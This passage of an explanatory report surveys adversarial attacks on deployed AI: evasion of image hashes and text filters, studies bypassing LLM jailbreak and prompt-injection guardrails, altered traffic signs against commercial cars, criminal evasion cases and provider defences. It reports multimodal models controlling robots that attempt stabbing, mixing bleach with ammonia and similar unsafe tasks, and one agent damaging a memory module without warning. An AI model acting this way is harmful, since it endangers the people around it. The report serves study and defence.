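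The total can still hide a serious harm to one person. Altering a particular picture raises an uploader's chance of getting it through from 24% to 91%. This makes little difference to a spammer with hundreds of interchangeable pictures, since about one in four gets through unaltered, but it greatly helps someone determined to post one intimate photograph of a former partner. The 67 extra pictures may be worse than average, since people are more likely to alter pictures they care about posting. Altered images have been found on Chinese platforms, so some people do make the effort, but nobody knows what share of uploads they account for.

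### Text filters

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) tested a service that scores how toxic a comment is. They slightly altered insulting sample comments from the service's website, leaving them easy to read. The scores consistently fell to the level of harmless comments, and one dropped from 84% to 20%. The service also wrongly gave high scores to sentences that denied an insult, such as a statement that something is not stupid.

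More recently, in *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, Hackett, Birch and colleagues (2025) tested six filters that protect chatbots by screening text for jailbreaks and prompt injection, including products from Microsoft and Meta. In some cases, their attacks evaded detection 100% of the time.

Changes to text are harder to hide than changes to a picture because a reader can see every altered letter, but someone posting an insult usually only needs readers to understand it. People have long used misspellings and code words to get round filters without calculating anything, so the easier alternatives to adversarial examples that sceptics point to are especially easy to find in text.

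### Recognising known pictures

A perceptual hash is supposed to stay nearly the same when an image is resized or compressed, so that a platform can still recognise the copy, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. *It's Not What It Looks Like* (Hao, Luo and colleagues, 2021) describes how software makes a perceptual hash: it smooths or otherwise simplifies the picture, extracts features that survive ordinary editing, and rounds these to a short string of ones and zeros.

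The platform compares the string with those in its database. Write h(X) for the code of an uploaded picture X, d for the share of digits in which two codes differ, and T for a threshold. The upload counts as a match if

d(h(X), h(Y)) ≤ T

for at least one picture Y in the database. Hao and colleagues found that researchers mostly set T between 0.1 and 0.4. With a code of 64 digits, that means accepting a picture as a match even if 6 to 25 of the digits differ.

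*Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) defines two errors that an image-matching system can make. A missed match, in which the software fails to recognise a copy of a picture in the database, leaves an abuse image in circulation. A false match, in which it links an unrelated picture to the database, can lead to an accusation against an innocent person. Raising the threshold reduces missed matches but causes more false ones.

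An attacker can try to cause false matches or missed matches. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), human checks can limit the harm from false matches. They can't help with missed matches, because nobody reviews a picture the software didn't flag.

Hao and colleagues altered pictures to cause missed matches on four live reverse image search engines, which people use to trace where a picture came from. On TinEye and Microsoft's Bing, the original and related pictures disappeared from the first page of results every time, and on Google they disappeared 64% of the time. On Yandex, the alterations mainly filled the results with unrelated pictures. One example was a campaign photograph of the American politician Stacey Abrams that had been doctored to add the word "Communist" to a sign. A Google search for the doctored photograph still led to the original, but a search for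 an altered version of it did not.

Researchers disagree about the robustness of the perceptual hashes that filters use to detect abuse images. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, concluded that Apple's NeuralHash was not robust, even against standard image edits. But *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports that NeuralHash and two other widely used hashes, PhotoDNA and PDQ, held up well, partly because of random variation in the hash codes. The findings may differ partly because the two groups used different limits for how much an attack could alter a picture and how much the code had to change for the attack to count as a success.

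Evasion still seems to be an open problem. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) describes a way to strengthen eight hashing systems, including NeuralHash, by preparing a picture before its owner publishes it. This could suit a photographer or a news agency, but it is much less useful against abuse images because the people who first share them won't cooperate. Replacing a weak hash can also be difficult because a platform may be unable to transfer its existing database to a new hash.

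### Apple's plan to check photographs on phones

In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to look for known child sexual abuse images among photographs customers uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service. *Security Threat Model Review of Apple's Child Safety Features* (Apple, 2021) describes the steps. The phone would compute a NeuralHash code for each photograph before uploading it and compare the code with an encrypted database. The result of a single comparison would be hidden from both the phone and Apple. Once an account passed a threshold, initially about 30 matches, Apple could open low-resolution copies of the matching pictures. Apple would check these copies with a second, independent hash, and a person would then review them before Apple closed the account and reported its owner.

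The threshold was there to prevent false accusations. Apple had compared 100 million photographs with the database and found three false matches. Three is a small number to build an estimate on, but the true rate for similar photographs is very likely below nine in 100 million. Apple assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, about 33 times what it had measured. (Apple called this margin two orders of magnitude, which is an overstatement.)

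The number of false matches to expect in one account, λ, is the number of photographs multiplied by the error rate. If false matches occur independently, the chance of 30 or more is approximately

e^(−λ) × λ³⁰ / 30!

For a library of 5 million photographs, λ is 5 at Apple's assumed rate, and the chance is roughly one in 40 trillion. That fits Apple's promise of less than one in a trillion for any account.

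The promise covers only accidental matches, though. It does not apply if someone makes harmless pictures that match the database and gets 30 of them into a victim's library. Struppek and colleagues warned that a government or organisation controlling such a system could spread manipulated pictures on social media, so that the system would flag users who had downloaded enough of them. In response, Apple pointed to the second hash, which it had included to catch manipulated pictures, and to the human reviewers, who would see that the pictures did not show abuse.

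That answer is convincing if the attacker uses a picture of a cat, but less convincing if the attacker uses legal pornography, because a reviewer would have to judge a person's age from a low-resolution copy. The attacker would still have to fool two different hash functions, so the risk to an ordinary user was probably small. But nobody could calculate that risk the way Apple calculated the risk of accidental matches.

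The plan was weaker against missed matches. Its threshold of 30 would have missed anyone who stored fewer known images. The hash also had to run on the customer's phone, where anyone with enough skill could study it, so Apple would have lost the secrecy that makes a closed service harder to attack. Struppek and colleagues concluded that evasion would most likely always be possible in a system that runs on the user's device. Apple's document gives a measured rate for false matches but none for missed ones.

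Privacy groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected that the technology could be used to track other kinds of material, which would be a problem even if the hash never made a mistake (Fortune, 2021). Apple replied that the database would contain only entries supplied by at least two child safety organisations in countries under different governments, and that it would refuse requests to add anything else. Apple still delayed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, after what KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) describes as a backlash over privacy. According to AppleInsider, Apple said it would instead invest in a feature that warns children about nude pictures.

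Dropping the plan removed the risk of falsely accusing customers, but it also meant that the system would never catch known abuse images. Two people using the names Amy and Jessica sued Apple for failing to limit the spread of such images on iCloud. BNN Bloomberg's *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material* (2026) reports that Noël Wise, a federal judge in California, dismissed the case in July 2026. Wise said that no existing law requires companies to search for this material and that it was up to lawmakers to fix the problem.

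## When a wrong reading causes physical harm

People can often correct a wrong label or transcript before it hurts anyone. Cars and robots leave less time to correct a mistake because their software turns camera images into movement. The danger of an adversarial example then depends on what the rest of the machine does with the wrong reading. In tests on commercial cars, most altered signs did not fool the complete system. Robots run by multimodal models did much worse, and often followed dangerous instructions even when nobody had altered their camera images.

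### Altered signs and commercial cars

Many cars use a camera behind the windscreen to read traffic signs and display them on the dashboard. Researchers had shown that stickers could hide a sign from this kind of software, but mostly in tests on academic models. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, ran the first large test on commercial cars. They borrowed or rented four of these five models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They agreed with the companies not to say which four.

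Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed limit signs (one car could do both). The researchers used transfer attacks, making stickers with three published methods and two public models. That gave 30 combinations of attack, car and sign. They tried each combination three times on the roof of a car park in bright afternoon sun, driving at 5 mph for safety. The cars recognised every unaltered sign.

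Two of the 30 combinations worked all three times, both hiding the stop sign from the same car. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the methods. The rates in those papers also poorly predicted which attacks would work. The method with the highest reported transfer rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, while one with a reported rate of 18.9% produced one of the two successes.

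The 6.67% is an average over good and bad choices of sticker, so it understates the danger to the one vulnerable car. Three runs is also a small number, since an attack that works half the time has a one-in-eight chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading systems sold in the US in 2023. That estimate is generous, because they counted every car the five brands sold but tested only one model each from four of them.

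An attack counted as successful if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The researchers did not test whether any car would drive through a junction without stopping.

### Why one correct reading is enough

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rate may be a design they call spatial memorisation. Once a car recognises a sign, it stores the sign and its location until it has passed that spot. To test for this, they showed a sign to a parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory after a full minute, whereas ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for three seconds at most.

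This makes it harder to hide a real sign and easier to plant a false one. Suppose the car's camera takes five pictures as it approaches, and a single correct reading is enough for the car to store the sign:

| Attack | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Picture 4 | Picture 5 | Pictures misread | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding a real stop sign | No sign | No sign | Stop sign | No sign | No sign | 80% | The car displays the sign, so the attack fails |
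| Planting a false stop sign | No sign | No sign | Stop sign | No sign | No sign | 20% | The car displays the sign, so the attack succeeds |

Most researchers had measured success as the share of pictures the model misreads. The first attack scores four times as high as the second on that measure, but only the second works.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let m be the number of moments in which the car could store a reading, and x the chance that the attack fools the model in each. If the moments are independent, the chances of success are

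hiding a sign: xᵐ

planting a false sign: 1 − (1 − x)ᵐ

Suppose an attack has an independent 50% chance of working at each of five moments. Hiding an object, which must work at all five, succeeds about 3% of the time, while planting one, which must work at least once, succeeds about 97% of the time. A test of the model alone would give 50% for both, overestimating the success rate of hiding and underestimating that of planting by about 47 percentage points each.

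The gap is about as large with real attacks. Wang and colleagues printed altered stop signs and photographed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. When the attacker had full access to the model, the three methods hid the sign in 47.5%, 56.8% and 87.1% of pictures. They estimated that these success rates would fall to 5.2%, 6.6% and 45.1% against a car with spatial memorisation travelling at 25 to 35 mph. The first method's rate fell so steeply because it hid the sign in 89% of pictures from the last five metres but in only 3% of those from 15 to 20 metres away, where the car would have a clear chance to read it.

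These estimates are probably somewhat too low, because the moments are not independent. A sticker that works from 20 metres away is more likely than average to work from 18. Memory also can't fully explain the failures in the car park. One car had lost the sign from memory after 20 seconds, yet all six attacks on it failed, and the only car the stickers fooled was one with the longer memory.

The low speed probably helped the cars too. At 5 mph, a car takes about 13 seconds to cover the last 30 metres, compared with a little over two seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and a sticker works 80% of the time in each second, the attacker's chance of success under the formula is about 5% at 5 mph and 61% at 30 mph. The car park result may therefore understate the risk on ordinary roads.

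Wang and colleagues did not test false signs on the cars. For one published pair of transfer attacks, they estimated a 12.4% success rate for hiding a stop sign and 64.2% for planting a false one. If that difference holds for commercial cars, false signs may be the bigger problem.

### Robots that act on what they can't see

General-purpose multimodal models can now control robots directly, choosing each movement from the latest camera pictures. Robocurve, which Y Combinator lists as a public benefit corporation that evaluates AI and robots, tested what happens when the pictures are bad. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report from November, describes the tests.

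Five models took turns controlling a real robot with two arms and three cameras: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. Robocurve gave them five tasks that a safe system should refuse. They were to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, lower an electrical socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, and make someone a drink from a bottle of bleach. The instructions stayed the same while the pictures changed:

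| What the model saw | Unsafe attempts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pictures | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| Blurred pictures | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| Pictures altered to make the task look harmless | 291 of 300 | 97% |

In the altered pictures, an apple replaced the doll, a saucepan replaced the toaster, and the chemical bottles had the labels of ordinary drinks. The real objects stayed where they were. Gemini 4 Argon was the most cautious model, attempting 45% of the unsafe tasks with blurred pictures and 85% with altered ones. The other four models attempted 97% to 100% with blurred pictures.

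The 88% rate for blurred video is more worrying than the 97% rate for altered video, because a person watching blurred video would know that they couldn't see properly and would probably stop before using a knife. A person watching the altered video would also see an apple and have no reason to refuse, so this was closer to a forged camera feed than to an adversarial example. Blurring also needs no attacker, since a dirty lens or poor light can have a similar effect. It accounts for 61 of the 70 percentage points by which the altered video raised the rate of unsafe attempts.

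These percentages are rates of attempts, not injuries. The containers were empty and the socket had no power. Robocurve used another AI model to judge the attempts and did not check where the objects ended up.

Forging the pictures may also be difficult in practice. *Seeing is Not Believing* (2026), a study of forged robot data, describes faking several live camera feeds at once as impractical. A robot that takes pictures only between movements might be an easier target, because the attacker would have to alter a few still pictures instead of continuous video.

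An attacker who can't reach the video feed can still change what the camera sees. UC Santa Cruz says its researchers used misleading images against OpenAI's older GPT-4o model and an open alternative. They reported success rates of up to 81.8% on driving scenes and 68.1% on simulated drone landings, and also tested printed images on a small robot car.

### Harm without an attack

Robots also do dangerous things when the pictures are clear. Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) gave six models control of a real robot and asked them to do five unsafe tasks (*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*). When the models controlled the position of the robot's grippers, they refused in 18% of 612 trials, compared with 72% of the equivalent requests in text. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every text request but never refused when controlling the real robot.

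Two of the tasks that Sun and colleagues used were to put a can of compressed air on a burner and to put a "black brick", which was a lithium battery pack, into water. The models refused these in 8 of 254 trials, so an attacker would gain almost nothing by altering the pictures. The models in Robocurve's later test were more cautious with clear pictures, probably because the dangers were easier to see.

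The models most often went ahead because they had misidentified the object. GPT-6 Sol, for example, never recognised the doll as a doll. Better vision would not be enough, though. In a simulation, Sun and colleagues told the models what every object was, and the refusal rate was 18%, compared with 19% when the models had to identify the objects from pictures. Some models read the labels on the bleach and ammonia correctly and still tried to mix them.

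The models also seemed to check for danger mainly at the start of a task. Only 12 of 214 refusals came partway through, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible in the first picture. Robots may therefore be easier to attack than cars with spatial memorisation, because an attacker may only need to manipulate the first picture rather than hide a traffic sign for the car's whole approach.

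*When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026) reports five real-robot trials. In one, GPT-6 Astra wiped a computer memory module with a wet tissue, and in another it poured water over the module. The module was in plain view both times, but GPT-6 Astra did not warn the user. The researchers ran each task only once, so the trials show that this can happen but not how often.

### What else could catch the mistake

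An attentive driver is probably the best protection when stickers hide a stop sign from the car, because people can still read the sign. That protection weakens if drivers come to rely on the display, and it disappears in a driverless taxi. False signs are harder for a driver to handle, because if the car brakes suddenly for one, the driver may not be able to override it before the car behind gets too close.

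A map that records stop signs could make a car stop even when its camera misses one. It would help less with false signs, because road crews put up temporary signs and a car can't safely ignore every sign missing from its map. Radar could detect another car crossing the junction, but it can't read a speed limit sign. Wang and colleagues judged the attacks by what the dashboard displayed, so their results don't show how well any of the four cars combines camera, map and radar data.

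Limiting a robot's force would make collisions less harmful, but it wouldn't prevent many of the accidents in these tests, because pouring bleach into a cup takes very little force. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* gives the example of a kettle, which a robot tilts the same way whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand.

The robot therefore has to assess the situation as well as the movement. In *Beyond alignment*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026) call for several layers of safeguards that account for the surroundings. Those layers need different sources of information to help much against an adversarial example, because a second model that checks the same altered picture may also identify the object as an apple.

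Deliberate alteration and ordinary poor vision need different remedies. *Seeing is Not Believing* recommends that secure hardware at the sensor sign each reading, so that other software on the robot can't forge or replay it. That would stop someone from replacing the doll with an apple in the video, but it wouldn't correct a picture blurred by a dirty lens or make a misleading poster less misleading. For blur, Robocurve's researchers recommend making the robot stop when it lacks information, even if the user tells it to continue. Such a robot would probably stop too often for some customers, but that seems acceptable when it is holding a knife.

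None of these tests measured injuries, and it would be hard to trace an injury to an adversarial example. If a car failed to stop at a junction and crashed, glare or an inattentive driver could explain the crash as well as a sticker on the stop sign could. Investigators would need the altered sign or the car's camera recordings to tell the difference, and someone could remove the sticker before they arrived.

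## What real attackers have been found doing

Altered pictures and web pages leave more evidence than a sticker on a road sign, because they often stay online long enough for researchers to collect them. One large study searched Chinese social media for them, and another searched the records of a phishing detector. Both found criminals using crude changes that anyone could see. Neither found a clear case of a criminal calculating a perturbation, but both used methods that could have missed some.

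### Pornographic advertisements on Chinese platforms

For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched about 4.04 million images for pornographic advertisements altered to get past a filter. They had collected the images in 2018 from Baidu Tieba, a large set of Chinese discussion forums, and Sina Weibo, a microblogging site. Both ban explicit pictures. Most of the altered advertisements they found promoted videos, websites and apps, but some promoted gambling or drugs, and a few promoted child sexual abuse material.

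Their software first kept the images that contained text or a QR code, since an advertisement has to tell buyers where to go. It then found the people in each picture and checked each one separately for explicit content, because an advertiser who hides all of it loses the audience. Finally, it ran the remaining images through detectors from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, and kept only those that at least one of the four failed to flag.

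This left 4,353 images, or about one in 930. Of these, 35.6% passed all four detectors. The best detector, Yahoo's, caught 39.7%, and the worst, Clarifai's, caught 28.5%.

The alterations were easy to see. Nearly half of the images had visible noise, about a third had something covering part of a body, a quarter were at an angle, and a fifth were blurry. Many combined several of these changes. The advertisers also distorted their QR codes. A common scanning program could not read 595 of the 1,430 codes, but WeChat, the app buyers were likely to use, could read them.

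The 35.6% does not measure an altered picture's chance of getting through, because the software discarded every image that all four detectors caught. About 1,550 images passed all four. If F is the number of altered advertisements that all four caught, the true share is

1,550 / (4,353 + F)

The share is 35.6% if F is zero and 17.8% if F is also 4,353. F is unknown, so 35.6% is best read as an upper limit for advertisements of this kind.

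The selection rule also did not show whether the alteration caused a detector to miss the picture. The 2019 tests of cloud filters showed that detectors also miss unaltered pornographic pictures, so some of these advertisements might have passed anyway. The alterations probably helped, though. When Yuan and colleagues made similar changes to 250 ordinary pornographic pictures, both Google's and Yahoo's detectors were less likely to flag them.

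The total is also uncertain. In a test on 500 images, 91% of those the software flagged were altered advertisements, but such advertisements made up half of the test set, compared with roughly one in a thousand images on the platforms. False alarms usually make up a larger share of flagged images when the target is that rare. However, the researchers describe more than 4,000 of their finds as confirmed.

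Some of the failures may have had little to do with the quality of the detectors. At least 588 of the images that Baidu's commercial detector caught came from Baidu's own forums. Baidu may not have run that detector on every upload, may have used a more lenient setting, or may not yet have removed the images it flagged.

### The search for calculated alterations

Yuan and colleagues also searched their collection for the nearly invisible perturbations that academic researchers study, and found none. To check that their software could have found them, they generated 200 adversarial examples against Yahoo's detector. It missed all 200, while their software caught 196.

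This is good evidence that calculated perturbations were rare in these advertisements in 2018. However, the researchers looked only for images that got past all four detectors, so they would have missed an image altered to fool one detector if any of the other three caught it.

The advertisers had little reason to hide their changes, since a buyer doesn't mind some noise in a picture. They also posted in bulk, as Facebook's spammers do. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 different images, and 1,238 of those were versions of the same picture.

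Banning accounts worked on Baidu even when picture filters failed. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 accounts that had posted the advertisements. On Weibo, 399 of 472 accounts were still active, but the researchers had collected Weibo's images later, so it had less time to act.

The results may not apply outside China. In a small check of Twitter, the researchers found six such advertisements among 80,000 images, about a fourteenth of the rate on the Chinese platforms. They suggest that China's stricter rules give advertisers more reason to disguise their pictures.

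These pictures are adversarial examples even though the changes are visible, so criminals do use adversarial examples against live services. But the study did not find criminals using the mathematical methods that most of the research is about.

### Phishing pages that confused a detector

Apruzzese and colleagues found much the same in phishing, where criminals build web pages that imitate a company's login page to steal passwords. They studied a commercial detector that inspects screenshots of pages and sends those it can't classify with confidence to human analysts. In July 2022 it processed hundreds of thousands of pages, and it could not confidently classify 9,174 of those imitating the 40 most popular targets.

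Two of the researchers checked these pages by eye until they had found 100 that could be adversarial examples. They had to look through 4,600 pages, so only about 2% looked like deliberate evasion. The detector had trouble with the rest because they were unlike anything in its training data, for example when a company had a new logo.

The tactics on the 100 pages were simple. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping it or other parts of the page (20). Some phishers left out the name (16) or the logo (13). Phishers have used tricks like these for decades to stop software from reading the text in an image.

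This sample has a different gap from the Chinese one. Analysts never saw pages that the detector confidently passed, so the sample could not have included the most successful attacks, the kind a skilled attacker would aim for. It also left out pages that the detector confidently blocked, leaving only attacks that partly worked. Choosing pages by eye could also have excluded perturbations too small to see.

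The study therefore shows that simple tricks are common among pages that confuse a detector, but it does not show that they account for most successful evasion. The researchers' view that phishers would choose simple methods over calculated ones is plausible, but it depends on their argument about costs as well as on these 100 pages.

### What query counts leave out

A contest in 2021 gives a rare look at how much human work an attack takes. The organisers gave contestants ten phishing pages and seven closed detectors. Contestants had to change each page so that it still looked the same to a user but every detector put the probability of phishing below 0.1. They could send as many queries as they liked, but the ranking favoured those who used fewer. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained the organisers' records of the four perfect scores:

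| Place | Queries | Day of last submission | What is known about the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 320 | 42 | Two scientists from the security company Kaspersky, using detailed knowledge of web pages |
| 2nd | 343 | 41 | Made their first submission on day 31 |
| 3rd | 608 | 12 | One person working alone |
| 4th | 9,982 | 42 | Probably automated, with little human effort |

Research papers usually measure an attack by the number of queries it uses. The winners used the fewest, and the fourth-place team used 31 times as many, or 9,982. But at about $1 per thousand queries, the price that Wu and colleagues give for image services, 9,982 queries would cost $10, less than most companies pay a security expert for an hour. The person in third place used almost twice as many queries as the winners but finished a month earlier.

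The low query counts were partly due to the rules. A public leaderboard showed everyone the count to beat. The winners said they had first considered building a copy of the detectors, which takes many queries but probably less human work, and changed their minds when they saw how few queries the leader had used. A criminal would have no such reason to use few queries unless the operator charged for them, limited them or watched for suspicious ones.

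A method that needs fewer queries therefore does not always take less work. The contest also does not show how easily a criminal could beat a commercial detector, because contestants saw an exact score after every query. A phisher who wanted feedback from the detector in the 2022 study would have to subscribe to the product, put up a page and wait to see whether the company blocked it.

### What the incident databases contain

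Public records include few clear cases of real attacks. In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. They found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". A keyword search can easily miss cases, since a journalist writing about a banned picture that stayed online may use neither term.

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 109 incidents added to the database from February to April 2026, which brought the numbering to 1,470. The database covers many kinds of AI failure, so its growth is not evidence that adversarial examples have become more common.

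MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, keeps a more specialised catalogue of attacks on AI systems called *ATLAS* (2026). It labels each case study as an incident or an exercise, meaning a test. The July 2026 release numbers its cases from 0 to 67, and eight of the first eleven describe work by researchers or security testers.

Later entries also include many tests. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* lists an exercise in which MITRE's own testers attacked a commercial face identification service. SecurityBrief's *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools* (2025) describes another, by the biometrics company iProov. These are some of the cases in the catalogue:

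| Target | Who attacked it | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Tay, a Microsoft chatbot | Twitter users | Data poisoning |
| Antivirus companies' malware models | An unnamed outsider | Data poisoning |
| China's tax-invoice system | Criminals | Fake video in place of the camera image |
| Online translation services | Researchers | Adversarial examples prepared on copies of the models |
| Proofpoint's email filter | Researchers | Adversarial examples prepared on a copy of the model |
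| Cylance's malware detector | Researchers | Malware combined with features of harmless files |
| A commercial face identification service | MITRE's testers | Adversarial examples in front of a camera |
| Remote identity checks | iProov's testers | Face-swapped video in place of the camera image |
| Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent | Microsoft's researchers | Getting the agent to leak confidential data |

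Every adversarial example in this table comes from a test. Several of these tests succeeded against commercial products, but they provide little evidence of how often criminals do the same thing.

*MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a recent project added more than 20 case studies to the ATLAS catalogue and expanded its coverage of AI agents and language models. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) presents recent malicious attacks, including some that targeted the computer systems hosting AI rather than the model itself.

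Public catalogues probably overstate the share of attacks that are researchers' tests, because researchers, unlike criminals, publicise their successes. Companies may also report attacks only in private. CTID's *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024) describes a scheme in which trusted contributors share anonymised incidents. Outsiders cannot tell how many of those incidents involve adversarial examples.

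### The Chinese tax-invoice fraud

The best-known crime in the catalogue is a fraud against a Chinese government system that used face recognition to check who was issuing tax invoices. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that Shanghai prosecutors charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

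The group bought personal details and high-quality photographs of real people on an online black market. They used an app to turn the photographs into videos in which the faces nodded, blinked and opened their mouths, as the identity check required. A modified phone then sent the videos to the system in place of its camera feed. The system accepted the fake identities, and the group used a shell company to issue false invoices to clients.

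The group replaced the whole camera feed with a forgery that might have fooled a person too, rather than subtly altering an image so that the model misread it. MITRE (2023) is therefore misleading in calling this an "adversarial attack". Its estimate of over $77 million in losses is also misleading. The prosecutors' figure of 500 million yuan, about $76 million, was the value written on the fake invoices, which need not be what the fraudsters earned or what the government lost.

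The case is still useful evidence about what criminals choose. They had a strong financial motive and years to work on defeating a live AI system, and they used an app and a modified phone. Biometric Update's *Hackers spoofed biometric authentication videos to steal millions in China* mentions online services that defeated face checks for 30 to 250 yuan, or about $5 to $38. At those prices, few fraudsters would have reason to learn how to calculate a perturbation.

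### Whether AI agents make attacks cheaper

Most of this evidence dates from before AI agents could do long programming tasks. Agents can now do much of the engineering that Konstantin Berlin of Sophos called the expensive part of an attack.

Criminals already use AI for ordinary hacking. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that 560 of the 832 accounts it studied, or 67.3%, had used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware. Only 54 had used it to move around inside a network they had broken into. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) adds that the data give reason to doubt that an attacker's technical skill is a good guide to the danger they pose.

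In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining security testing software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. This made attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but the NCSC said they exploited no new weaknesses.

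The NCSC described attacks on computer systems in general, so its finding is only indirect evidence about adversarial examples. It supports the idea that agents reduce the engineering work an attack requires, and it suggests that criminals have so far used the time saved to carry out more of the kinds of attack that already worked.

Cheaper engineering does not automatically favour calculated attacks, because agents can make crude alterations too. Suppose a tool for calculating perturbations costs E to build, and each picture it gets past a filter then costs c. A picture that gets through with crude alterations costs h. The tool pays for itself after

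E / (h − c) pictures

If the tool costs $20,000 to build (E), and each picture costs $0.10 to alter with it (c) or $1 to alter crudely (h), the break-even point is about 22,000 pictures. These figures are invented, but that is far more than the 1,325 pictures in the largest Chinese campaign. If an agent can build the tool for $500, the break-even point falls to about 560 pictures, and a campaign of 1,325 would have reason to switch. But if the agent also cuts the cost of crude alterations to $0.20, the break-even point rises to 5,000. Better filters lower it, because an advertiser has to make more crude pictures for each one that gets through.

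The finding that AI has brought attackers nothing new may also soon be out of date. On 1 December 2026 the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by the UK's AI Security Institute. A model that can pass this test could probably adapt published attack code to a commercial filter fairly easily, although the test did not involve fooling a classifier.

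## What service providers can do, and how well it works

If AI agents make calculated attacks cheaper, providers' defences will matter more. Before the model processes an upload, the provider usually checks the account, and may then use a query monitor and cleaning software. Afterwards, the provider can compare the model's answer with other information or ask a person to review it. Adaptive attacks have weakened several published defences, including the four query monitors in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023). Most defences still make some attacks slower or more expensive, but only some defences help against an attack prepared on another model.

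### Accounts and the price of getting caught

A service can ask for a payment card or a phone number, limit how much each account uploads, and suspend accounts that break the rules, much as Facebook's outer layers do. These measures cost the provider little and put attackers at risk of losing their accounts.

*Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, a 2023 study, puts the attacker's costs into a formula. Write Q for the number of queries, F for the number that the filter flags as forbidden, c for the cost of any query and p for the extra penalty when the filter flags one. The attack then costs

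Qc + Fp

In each of the six standard attacks the researchers measured, the filter flagged at least half of the queries. They then designed attacks that trigger fewer flags but send more ordinary queries. Some of these cut flagged queries by a third to a half but sent at least 350 times as many queries in total. The researchers estimate that such attacks are worthwhile only if a flagged query costs about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary one. By their figures, one attack avoids about 340 flagged queries by sending about 1.1 million extra ordinary ones, so it breaks even when a flagged query costs about 3,300 times as much.

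Closing accounts can push the ratio that high, because p is roughly the price of a new account divided by the number of violations an account survives. If a $7 account survives seven violations, each violation costs the attacker $1. If the platform closes the account after the first violation, each violation costs $7. Meta's published rules at the time restricted an account for one day after seven violations and for 30 days after ten, while users could put 1,000 photographs in a single album. The researchers guessed from this that a flagged query cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one.

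In another test, using 200 pictures and a commercial nudity detector, a standard attack typically needed 225 queries per picture, of which the detector flagged 172. A quieter version needed 311 queries but triggered only 79 flags, which makes it cheaper overall even if the penalty for each flag is no larger than the price of one ordinary query. If an account becomes useless after seven violations, the standard attack uses up 25 accounts and the quieter one 12. An attacker who could wait out a one-day restriction would need fewer. Closing accounts after two violations would raise the numbers to 86 and 40, but it would also shut out innocent users whose pictures the filter had misjudged twice.

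Penalties do little if the attacker can practise elsewhere. The company that sold the nudity detector expected customers to send it nude pictures, so it did not charge more for them. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can test altered pictures through a model's programming interface or a private social media account before using them in public.

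### Detecting a search in progress

A query-based attack sends many near-copies of one picture. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) proposes that a service keep a history of queries and look for these near-copies. The original version checked each account separately, so an attacker could evade it by using several accounts. *Blacklight* (2020) describes a monitor that compares short fingerprints of queries across all accounts. It often detected an attack after a handful of queries, while the attack would have needed thousands to succeed.

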